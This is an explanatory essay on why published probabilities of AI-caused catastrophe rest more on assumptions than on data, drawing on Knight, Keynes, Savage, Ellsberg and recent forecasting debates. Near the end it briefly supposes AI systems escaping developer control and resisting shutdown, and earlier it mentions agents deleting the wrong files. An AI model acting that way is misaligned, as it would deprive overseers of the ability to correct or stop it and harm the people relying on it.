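# When a risk estimate depends mostly on its assumptions rather than its data

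## What a risk estimate is made of

A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined harm happens by a defined date. Insurers and safety engineers routinely produce such estimates, mostly from counted events, such as the number of crashes among a given number of drivers. Nobody has counts for a harm that has never happened, so the estimator has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which are inputs that somebody chose or judged rather than observed. An estimate is assumption-driven if a different set of reasonable assumptions would produce a very different figure from the same data. Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are the best-known current case, and in September 2026 they became the subject of a loud public argument.

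Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values), publicly agreed that AI might wipe out humanity, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post and adds that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that improve themselves.

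The same week, the BBC asked about the figure in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), gives his reason, which is that humanity has never before met a technology that may soon be smarter than people. He was still willing to reject some estimates, and by the same account thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

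*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 2% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, defined as a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of everyone by about September 2036, so the fivefold difference is not a disagreement about the same event.

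Those differences widen the disagreement. Everyone dying by 2036 would also count as the panel's catastrophe, which has a later deadline. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must therefore give the panel's event a probability of at least 10%, and probably much more. A panel member who holds the median view can't consistently put extinction by 2036 above 2%, and presumably puts it far lower.

### How the event and the date get lost

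People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind a p(doom), for "probability of doom", but the term doesn't specify which event is meant. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as the chance of societal collapse, but *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) counts the safety researcher Paul Christiano among Hubinger's supporters, though Christiano had spoken of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive.

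Dates also get misreported. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date. The date probably comes from Coxon, who had written that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage. Readers seem to have combined his deadline with Hubinger's number, producing a forecast that neither man made.

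Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, raised a different objection later that month, saying the 10% figure is "not grounded on science". Hinton had already conceded most of this in August, when he told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is making "a wild guess". The two men agree about where the number comes from but disagree about what follows. Huang wants an end to predictions. Hinton replied in October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows why a modest chance of a terrible outcome can be reason enough for caution. But it doesn't support the 10% figure, because the chance of a bus crash can be estimated from records of past crashes, and the risk Hinton describes has no such record.

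In October, Harford criticized how people use these figures. He starts with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who made expert predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. That method is of little use for a forecast that all humans will die. Harford adds that people also use predictions to fill conversation, attract attention and build reputations. Even an accurate forecast can answer the wrong question. He describes a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have been unprepared for laptops and games consoles.

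Harford's mainframe story is a more serious objection to p(doom) figures than people's bad reasons for trading them. Those reasons don't make the figures wrong, and Harford doesn't claim they do. The mainframe objection would apply even to a figure that everybody trusted, because a single probability of doom doesn't identify which failure to guard against.

### What a probability can mean

On one reading, a probability is a long-run frequency. A one-in-six chance of rolling a four means fours make up about a sixth of a long series of rolls. Human extinction can happen at most once, so Hubinger's 10% estimate cannot be a frequency in this sense.

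A probability can be a degree of belief. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, though nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Degrees of belief follow the same arithmetic as frequencies. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and a narrow event is never more probable than a broader one that contains it. The comparison of Hubinger with the panel relies on this second rule. A person who breaks these rules will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens.

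The arithmetic doesn't determine how high an estimate should be. One person may put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and another at 30%, and each may be internally consistent. For ordinary questions, forecasters can check their estimates against frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability should occur. This check needs many forecasts with known outcomes.

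Many published figures are also conditional, which means that they hold on the supposition that something else is true. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* supplies a pair of examples. The median expert on its panel gave a global AI catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Suppose one forecaster accepts both numbers and, to keep things simple, allows for no speed in between. With p as the probability of rapid progress, that forecaster's overall figure is

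p × 5% + (1 − p) × 1%

If p is 25%, the answer is 2%. If p is 75%, the answer is 4%. The overall risk has doubled, although the forecaster's view of how dangerous each kind of progress would be has not moved at all. (The panel's own medians need not combine this neatly, since a different person may sit in the middle on each question.)

Dropping or adding a condition changes the claim. Maxwell's summary says that Hubinger's 10% applies "without proper safeguards", but those words do not appear in Hubinger's post. A survey that the University of Queensland (2026) described in June does include such a condition. Its experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them, but only 5 of 24 with pragmatic countermeasures. Catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so its 10% is hardly comparable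 to Hubinger's.

### Data, theory and judgement

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* distinguishes between risk estimates based on data, on theory and on judgement.

Car insurers base their risk estimates on data. They start with a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. This could be drivers in the same city, narrowed by age or type of car. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by roughly 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

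The essay's example of an estimate based on theory is Sherlock Holmes, who says before a stakeout that the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. He treats the man's behaviour as predictable and only the jewel's location as uncertain. He derives the figure from this model, without any statistics on burglars, so it is only as reliable as the model.

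An estimate rests on judgement when a forecaster weighs whatever seems relevant and names a figure. The essay argues that such a subjective probability still needs data or theory behind it, and merely excuses the forecaster from showing them. This criticism goes a little too far, because a person may have absorbed real evidence without being able to lay out their reasoning, and the essay itself accepts that trained forecasters do well on geopolitical questions. But a reader who sees only the number can't tell whether it reflects such evidence or a hunch.

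Real estimates mix the three. Even the insurer used judgement to pick the reference class, and according to the essay, no class is uniquely correct. Mixtures can mislead, because a calculation looks like theory even when its inputs are guesses. For example, some researchers have tried to predict how much computing an artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would need. Several assume that it would take about as many computations as a human brain, and then assume a number for the brain. The arithmetic is sound, but both assumptions are open to dispute, and the result has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

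A probability can describe randomness in the world or a lack of knowledge. Before a coin toss, a 50% probability of heads describes randomness, or something close to it. After the toss, while someone's hand covers the coin, the probability is still 50%, but it now describes only a lack of knowledge, which a look at the coin would resolve. Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems to be of this second kind. Whether a given training method produces systems that resist human control is a fact about the method that nobody yet knows. A 10% estimate of catastrophe means that the estimator doesn't know whether it will happen, thinks survival is much more likely, and should be ready to change the estimate a lot in response to good evidence. Some people think this kind of ignorance shouldn't be given a probability at all, a position that goes back to the economist Frank Knight's distinction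 between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

### One number from many

When several people estimate a risk, someone has to choose how to combine their estimates. If the probabilities are small, this choice can affect the result more than the estimates themselves, for example when three experts put a risk at 0.01%, 1% and 30%.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.01 + 1 + 30) / 3 | about 10% |
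| Median | the middle value | 1% |
| Geometric mean | cube root of (0.01 × 1 × 30) | about 0.7% |

A newspaper could report "experts see a 10% risk" or "experts see a risk below 1%" from the same three answers, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. Raising the 30% to 60% increases the mean to about 20%, leaves the median unchanged, and raises the geometric mean only slightly, to 0.8%. The geometric mean works on ratios, so it is very sensitive to low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Cutting the lowest answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers the geometric mean to about 0.14% but barely changes the mean.

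Each way of averaging the three experts' estimates has a rationale. The mean is right for someone who thinks that exactly one expert is correct and has no idea which. The median is the middle opinion, however extreme the others are. The geometric mean suits people who disagree by factors, where going from 0.1% to 1% seems as large a step as going from 1% to 10%. The experts' estimates don't determine which rationale applies, so the method of averaging is itself an assumption.

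### Asteroids, where the method works

Estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts rest mostly on data and theory, even though nobody has witnessed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. They extend that relation to impacts larger than any observed, and separately estimate the energy at which an impact would become a global catastrophe.

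A common form for such a relation is a power law:

N(E) = N₀ × (E / E₀)^(−b)

Here N(E) is the yearly number of impacts with at least energy E, N₀ is the observed yearly number with at least some smaller energy E₀, and b sets how quickly impacts become rarer as energy increases. In an invented example, impacts of energy E₀ or more happen once a year, and the catastrophe threshold is a million times E₀. With b at 0.9, an impact above the threshold comes about once in 250,000 years. With b at 0.8 it comes about once in 63,000 years, and with b at 1.0 once in a million. The data are for small impacts, and a difference of 0.2 in the slope b fitted to them changes the estimated rate of catastrophic impacts about sixteenfold.

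The extrapolation therefore needs support, and astronomers can check the far end of the asteroid curve against independent evidence. Telescopes have found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and craters on the Moon preserve a long record of large impacts.

Assumptions remain even so:

- The relation between size and frequency holds across the gap between the small impacts and the large ones.
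- The average rate of the past continues over the period of the forecast.
- Objects that astronomers know only as points of light have typical densities and speeds, from which the energy follows.
- Catastrophe begins at a particular energy.

The last of these inputs is the least certain. The essay calls asteroid impact a purely physical system, which is fair for the collision but much less so for the death toll. How many people die in the years after a large impact depends on harvests, food stocks and whether governments keep trading, none of which orbital mechanics can predict. Still, a critic can dispute the death toll estimate without disputing the impact rate.

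Some people advocate something like the asteroid method for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a dashboard on which AI models forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Despite his doubts about p(doom), Harford sees an advantage in this, because smaller losses are observable and "might well tell us something about larger risks". That may be true, but a large asteroid impact is the same kind of event as a small one, with more energy. No established law connects the frequency of small AI accidents with the frequency of enormous ones, and the two may not even share a cause. A thousand cases of software agents deleting the wrong files could be excellent data on careless agents but almost useless for estimating the risk from a system that sets out to escape control.

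## Deciding whether a risk can be given a probability at all

Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that some risks have no measurable probability. He began with a loss that businesses can predict. Some champagne bottles burst before they can be sold, and although nobody can tell which ones will, the share is nearly constant, so the maker treats the loss as a fixed cost and adds it to the price. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all, and he concluded that losses with a known probability can't be the reason, because businesses can treat them as ordinary costs. He argued that profit has to come from something nobody can price in advance.

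Knight sorted probabilities by how alike the underlying cases are. Throws of a perfect die differ only by chance, so anyone can work out the one-in-six probability of a four without throwing it. Buildings differ in other ways, so a fire insurer has to count fires among roughly similar ones. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces a situation so particular that, in Knight's view, there is no useful group of past cases to count. The manufacturer can only make what Knight called an estimate, and then judge how far to trust it. If the manufacturer puts that trust at two chances in three, the fraction looks just like the insurer's, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability. He reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty".

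Knight called the difference between statistics and estimates a matter of degree, because no two cases are exactly alike and hardly any case is unlike everything else. His line was therefore less sharp than people now tend to suppose. He also accepted that the distinction makes no difference to what a person should do in a single decision taken by itself. For example, someone who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, has to bet as if the chances were even.

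The distinction matters to an insurer because measured losses can be pooled, with many small premiums paying for a few fires. Knight thought a sensible person treats most gambles similarly, as one of many in a lifetime, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. Human extinction is the extreme case of that exception, because the risk couldn't be pooled even if its probability were known to be exactly 1%.

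John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise, he treated probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies. Sometimes the evidence justifies a number, sometimes only a ranking, and sometimes neither. In his example, someone setting out for a walk sees a high barometer but black clouds. Keynes thought there might be no answer to whether rain was more likely than not, and that the walker could reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

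One of Keynes's examples is a court case about a beauty competition. A woman had reached the last 50, with 12 equal prizes on offer, when she lost the chance to win one because of the organizer's breach of duty. The court had to put a value on that chance. One judge reasoned from the average, about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which improved her prospects by an unknown amount, and the result also depended on the organizer's personal taste. Keynes commented that the court could get a number only by ignoring part of the evidence. He accepted this as rough justice, since she had clearly lost something.

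Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) applied the idea to economics in *The General Theory of Employment*. He counted roulette as fully calculable, life expectancy as slightly uncertain and the weather as moderately so. His most uncertain examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and about such things he wrote, "We simply do not know." He argued that people who have to act anyway behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present will last, trust current prices or copy the majority, and because the resulting opinion has so little basis, it can change violently. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating measurable risk as the special case, with uncertainty varying by degrees.

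### Probabilities inferred from choices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected Keynes's claim that most probabilities have no numerical value. In 1926 he proposed measuring a belief by the bets the believer would accept. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at much the same idea, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built it into a general theory of choice.

A simple version of the method works for any event whose outcome can settle a bet. A person chooses between winning $100 if a European war begins within ten years and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. The person will choose the bet on war if none of the balls are red, and the urn if all of them are. The preference switches somewhere in between, and if it switches at 15 red balls, this person's probability of war is 15%. The method needs no record of past wars or theory of what causes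 them.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, and exactly one set of probabilities fits those preferences. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value to the person multiplied by its probability. Savage offered the conditions as rules a reasonable person would want to follow, and did not assume that everyone follows them.

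We can't infer a probability of extinction from bets, but we can infer a range from choices among precautions. A government that pays for one safety measure and rejects another acts as though the probability lies within some range, even if no official wrote that range down.

This resolves the objection that a unique event can't have a probability, but not Knight's objection, because the 15% describes the person who made the choice. Another person could follow all of Savage's rules and switch at 60 red balls. Both figures are probabilities in Savage's sense, though there may be no facts about the world to support either.

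### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether reasonable people always have the single switching point that the method requires. His best-known example uses an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every bet pays $100 or nothing.

| The bet pays if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
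| Black or yellow | 60 |

A person first chooses between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". According to *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, an essay that sets the same puzzle with other colours, people most often choose red first and then "black or yellow", the pair certain to have 60 winning balls.

No single probability for black fits both answers. Call it b. Red has probability 1/3, so yellow has 2/3 − b. Someone who prefers red to black must believe that

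1/3 > b

The probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which comes to 1 − b, and the probability of "black or yellow" is 2/3. Someone who prefers the latter must believe that

2/3 > 1 − b, and therefore b > 1/3

The two choices also break one of Savage's conditions, that an outcome which makes no difference between two options shouldn't affect the preference between them. A yellow ball loses either bet in the first choice and wins either bet in the second.

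The common pattern can cost a person money. Someone who holds both the black bet and the "red or yellow" bet is certain to receive $100, because exactly one of them will pay. The same is true of someone who holds both the red bet and the "black or yellow" bet. A person who pays $1 to trade black for red, and another $1 to trade "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", has therefore spent $2 to end up with the same certain $100. A defender of Savage can call that a plain mistake, but a defender of Ellsberg can reply that anyone who saw both trades together would refuse them, and that it is still reasonable to want known odds on a single bet.

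Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, insisted that such choices are deliberate and orderly. He thought that many people, without expecting the worst, act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. If he was right, reasonable people don't always act on a single probability for each event, though Savage's rules may still be the better guide to choosing well. The choices also don't show that black has no probability, since a person could treat the unknown colours as symmetrical, put black at 1/3 and be indifferent both times.

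Ellsberg, too, supported subjective probability, according to Zappia in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, but he was among the supporters who could not see why Savage insisted on such a strict version. Savage's strict version remains the mainstream view, according to Moscati and Zappia in *Between Worlds*, although theorists now have several models that allow for Ellsberg's pattern.

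Our ignorance about the urn is also very limited. There are only three colours, there can be at most 60 black balls, and anyone allowed to open the urn could count them.

### A range instead of a number

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed a position between Knight's and Savage's, now called imprecise probability. From the 1970s Levi argued that when the evidence doesn't settle which of several probabilities is right, a person may hold the whole set of them. Walley defined the ends of such a range as prices. The lower end is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the least they would sell one for. Somebody might pay up to 5 cents, sell only for 30 cents or more, and do nothing in between, which Savage's theory doesn't allow.

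This explains the choices people usually make about the urn. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who compares the lowest possible probabilities will choose red over black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3).

The main difficulty is deciding how wide the range should be. One of Walley's methods starts from the number of trials, n, and the number of times the event happened, k. The probability then lies between

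k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

where s is a positive number that the analyst picks, with larger values expressing more caution. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 calendar years from 1946 to 2025. If each year counts as one trial, the yearly probability lies between 0 and 1.2% when s is 1, or between 0 and 2.4% when s is 2. The choice of s doubles the upper end, and treating 1962 and 1995 as repeats of the same trial is a further assumption.

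There are no comparable trials for AI extinction, so n is zero and the formula gives a range from 0 to 100% whatever the value of s. An analyst can narrow that range only by judging some values too high or too low, and must then defend both ends instead of a single number. Giving a range is still more candid, because it shows disagreement that a single figure would hide, but a range of 1% to 20% can be as much an assumption as a figure of 10%.

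### Four ways a risk can resist a number

Since Savage's method can produce a number for almost anything, having a number proves little. Knight and Keynes were concerned with whether anything in the world could make one number better than another. A risk is unquantifiable in principle if at least one of these conditions holds and nobody can repair it:

- Nobody can define the event well enough to tell afterwards whether it happened.
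- Nobody can list the possible outcomes.
- The outcome depends on how people respond to the forecast, and there is no baseline to forecast instead.
- No evidence that anyone could obtain would favour one number over another.

A poor definition is the easiest of these to fix, but fixing it can change the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science so that the question could be answered. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought the exam-based question had little bearing on policy.

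An incomplete list of causes doesn't prevent a complete list of outcomes. Humanity either survives until 2100 or it doesn't, even if nobody can foresee every way it might end. But an estimator who adds up the probabilities of the different ways extinction could happen will leave out any that nobody has thought of. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error. A forecaster can add an allowance for such events, but it has to be a guess because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong.

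A forecast can change people's behavior so that no published number would be correct. Suppose a risk is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and they act only when the published figure is 5% or more. Publishing 10% lowers the risk to 1%, publishing 1% leaves it at 10%, and every other figure is wrong too. If the response is gradual, some figure may be correct. For example, if the risk starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point for each point in the published forecast, a forecast of 5% is correct.

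The usual fix is to forecast what would happen if nobody responded. One reader commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that this works for asteroids, which arrive whatever people do, and tolerably well for the climate, where analysts can project emissions without any effort to cut them. (Even for asteroids, the blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* notes that there is no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect one.) The method works badly for AI. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers won't buy a product that ignores instructions, so AI progress without safety work is not a realistic baseline.

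A probabilistic approach to extinction from AI can still be useful, contrary to the commenter's conclusion, because forecasters can state which response they are assuming. The University of Queensland survey did this by giving pairs of figures, one for inaction and one for pragmatic countermeasures. But someone then has to define inaction, so the problem of definition remains.

The evidence condition is about what anyone could find out, so one person's ignorance doesn't meet it. Titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer roughly 700 times too high, even though anyone could have looked up the evidence.

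### Well defined, but still dependent on assumptions

Many risks meet none of the four conditions and still have no trustworthy number. Titotal estimates one, the risk of a terrorist attack that kills everyone. The event is defined clearly enough, and researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, the kind of curve astronomers fit to asteroid impacts. Titotal extends the curve to the whole human population and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take it very seriously.

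The trend holds across about three powers of ten in the death toll, and the calculation extends it across seven more. If the trend line bends down very slightly, the estimate falls a thousandfold or more. The slope also varied over the period, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Two lines with exponents of 1.5 and 3 that meet at the edge of the data would differ by a factor of about 30 billion after seven more powers of ten.

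Knight's word "uncertainty" doesn't quite fit this case. Researchers have many past attacks to count, and a larger one would give them some information about the curve. The number comes from an assumption about the part of the curve where there are no data. A reader can reject that assumption, or try another, without concluding that the event has no probability.

### Looking for cases similar to AI extinction

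Narayanan and Kapoor call an estimate inductive if it is based on data, deductive if it is based on theory, and subjective if it is based on judgement. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has neither similar past cases nor a trusted model, so a subjective estimate of its probability has no solid basis.

Their argument about past cases is an instance of the reference-class problem, which is that there is no rule for choosing the right class. Knight mentions an old example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population at home. This didn't show that the islands were healthier, because the population at home includes infants and the very old. Comparing the soldiers with civilians of the same age and sex would help, but each refinement leaves fewer people to count. Knight argues that if everyone in a class were alike in every respect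 and in identical circumstances, either all of them would die or none would, so there would be no frequency left to measure.

Choosing a reference class is manageable when the plausible classes give similar answers, as they do for car insurance. It is harder in politics, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on the example of Greece possibly leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

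To estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They seem right about those two questions. Animal extinctions do show that a species can disappear because a more capable one wanted its habitat, but their frequency can't be turned into a probability that machines designed by people will drive people extinct.

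Much as Knight had done, they call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and they don't say that the problem is unique to AI. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They argue that present figures for AI extinction lack support, but allow that this could change.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that forecasters should still give numbers. People make claims about the future all the time, and stating them without numbers hides how much they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and suggest that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Hickman asks by how much. A critic who makes that kind of claim also has an opinion about the probability but hasn't stated it.

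Hickman's best evidence concerns a European war, which was Keynes's example of something nobody could calculate. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15 and 45% on January 28, then jumped to 70% on February 11. During those weeks, some commentators wrote that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24.

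One successful forecast can't show that the forecasters were well calibrated, but it counts against dismissing every unprecedented event as beyond estimation. It is weaker support for putting a probability on AI extinction, because Russia had invaded Ukraine before, its troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the forecasters were looking months ahead.

Hickman shows how numbers can expose a disagreement by imagining how two people would respond to a major AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from one in a million to one in a thousand. The worrier would raise theirs only from 10% to 10.2%. The attack would surprise the sceptic much more, because the sceptic had given it a 1% chance and the worrier had given it 80%.

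The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's one-in-a-million total for extinction by any route. (Hickman calls the sceptic's change of mind tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase.) The inconsistency somewhat supports using numbers, since the word "negligible" would have covered both of the sceptic's beliefs and nobody could have caught the conflict. But the check achieves little, because the sceptic could restore consistency by either raising the total or lowering the chance of extinction after an attack, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either.

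### Cars, nuclear war, cybercrime and extinction

| Risk | Definition | Outcomes | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | Clear | Known | Stable | Plentiful |
| Nuclear war | Clear once a threshold is set | Escalation hard to map | Depends on leaders' reactions | One war, some close calls |
| AI-enabled cybercrime | Depends on what counts as AI-enabled | New methods appear | Attackers and defenders adapt | Many cases, uneven reporting |
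| AI extinction | Clear, except for the cause | Routes cannot all be listed | Disputed | Disputed |

The risk of a car accident can, in principle, be given a probability. A driver who learns that young men crash more often may slow down a little, but not enough to make next year's premiums inaccurate, and insurers will soon correct a bad estimate as claims come in.

A forecaster of nuclear war must first choose whether to estimate the chance that one weapon is used or the chance of an exchange that destroys cities. How countries would respond matters a great deal, because the fear of escalation is part of what prevents it. Hickman cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today with forecasting a modern US presidential election from the results of the four held before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, partly because it makes people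 ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. Nuclear war can therefore be given a probability, but the number depends heavily on assumptions. The main dispute is over how to interpret the close calls. An analyst who counts each one as a near miss will get a much higher figure than one who takes them as proof that the safeguards work.

AI-enabled cybercrime shows that a risk can be new and still be forecast, because it happens often and analysts can add up the victims' financial losses. The main difficulty is deciding which crimes to include. If a thief uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email, one analyst will count the theft and another won't, and their totals could differ widely. Once they agree on a rule, they can reasonably forecast next year's losses, with wide margins for unreported crimes. A forecast for 2040 is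 much more doubtful, because by then attackers and defenders will be using tools that don't exist yet.

People disagree about whether human extinction caused by AI can be given a probability. The event is clear, although forecasters could disagree about whether AI caused it if, say, a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen. The lack of a natural baseline is serious, but a forecast can avoid much of this problem by stating which policies it assumes. Most of the disagreement is about what evidence could change a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor see little that could change anyone's mind in either direction. Hickman lists benchmark results, new laws and a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip industry as events that should change a forecast.

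Hickman's examples bear mostly on how fast AI will advance and who will control it. They bear much less on whether a very capable system would kill everyone, and forecasters' extinction estimates differ largely because they disagree about that. Still, if AI systems repeatedly escaped their developers' control and resisted attempts to shut them down, almost anyone would think extinction more likely. Anyone who agrees accepts that the risk can at least be ranked, in Keynes's sense, and so isn't wholly beyond probability. But the same events could move one forecaster's estimate from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 10% to 30%, without showing which starting estimate was right.

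## Measuring how much of an estimate comes from its data

A reader can find out how much of an estimate comes from evidence and how much from the forecaster's starting assumptions by listing the inputs, labeling each one by its origin, and changing them to see how far the estimate moves.

### Labelling the inputs

Nearly every input to a risk estimate can be labelled as observed (somebody counted or measured it), extrapolated (somebody extended a measured pattern beyond the data), elicited (experts supplied it as a judgement) or stipulated (the estimator simply chose it). As a hypothetical example, an analyst wants to estimate the chance that attackers with AI tools will break into at least one of a country's power companies next year.

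| Input | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts last year | Observed | The companies' logs |
| 10 to 30 attempts next year | Extrapolated | The trend in the logs |
| 1% to 19% of attempts succeed | Elicited | Security experts |
| Attempts succeed or fail independently | Stipulated | Convenience |

Attackers learn from failed attempts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the failure of the first 100 phishing attempts shapes the 101st. An analyst who assumes that every attempt is an independent and identical trial will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

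Whether an input counts as an observation or an extrapolation depends on how it is used. Every estimate of a future risk includes some extrapolation. For example, last year's crash rate is an observation about last year, but an insurer who uses it to set next year's premiums is extrapolating.

Some inputs are easy to overlook because everybody uses them. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer warned that people can mistake conventions for facts. He admitted that he had half believed errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), although he knew economists assume it only for convenience. Citing a published paper can also make a guessed number look like an observation until the reader follows the reference. The list of inputs should also include choices that aren't numbers, such as the definition of the harm, the reference class, the shape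 of a fitted curve and the method of averaging experts.

### Changing one input, then several

The simplest test changes one input and leaves the rest alone. In the power company example, the expected number of break-ins is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed:

| | 1% succeed | 19% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 30 attempts | 0.3 | 5.7 |

If an analyst starts with an estimate of 0.1, raising only the number of attempts increases it to 0.3, and raising only the success rate increases it to 1.9. Adding both increases to the starting estimate gives a worst case of 2.1. The actual worst case, with both raised, is 5.7 because of what statisticians call an interaction, in which more attempts do more damage when each is more likely to succeed.

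Changing assumptions one at a time can miss their effect entirely. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards both fail, and the analyst starts by assuming that both work. Changing either assumption alone doesn't change the result, so the analyst may conclude that neither safeguard matters.

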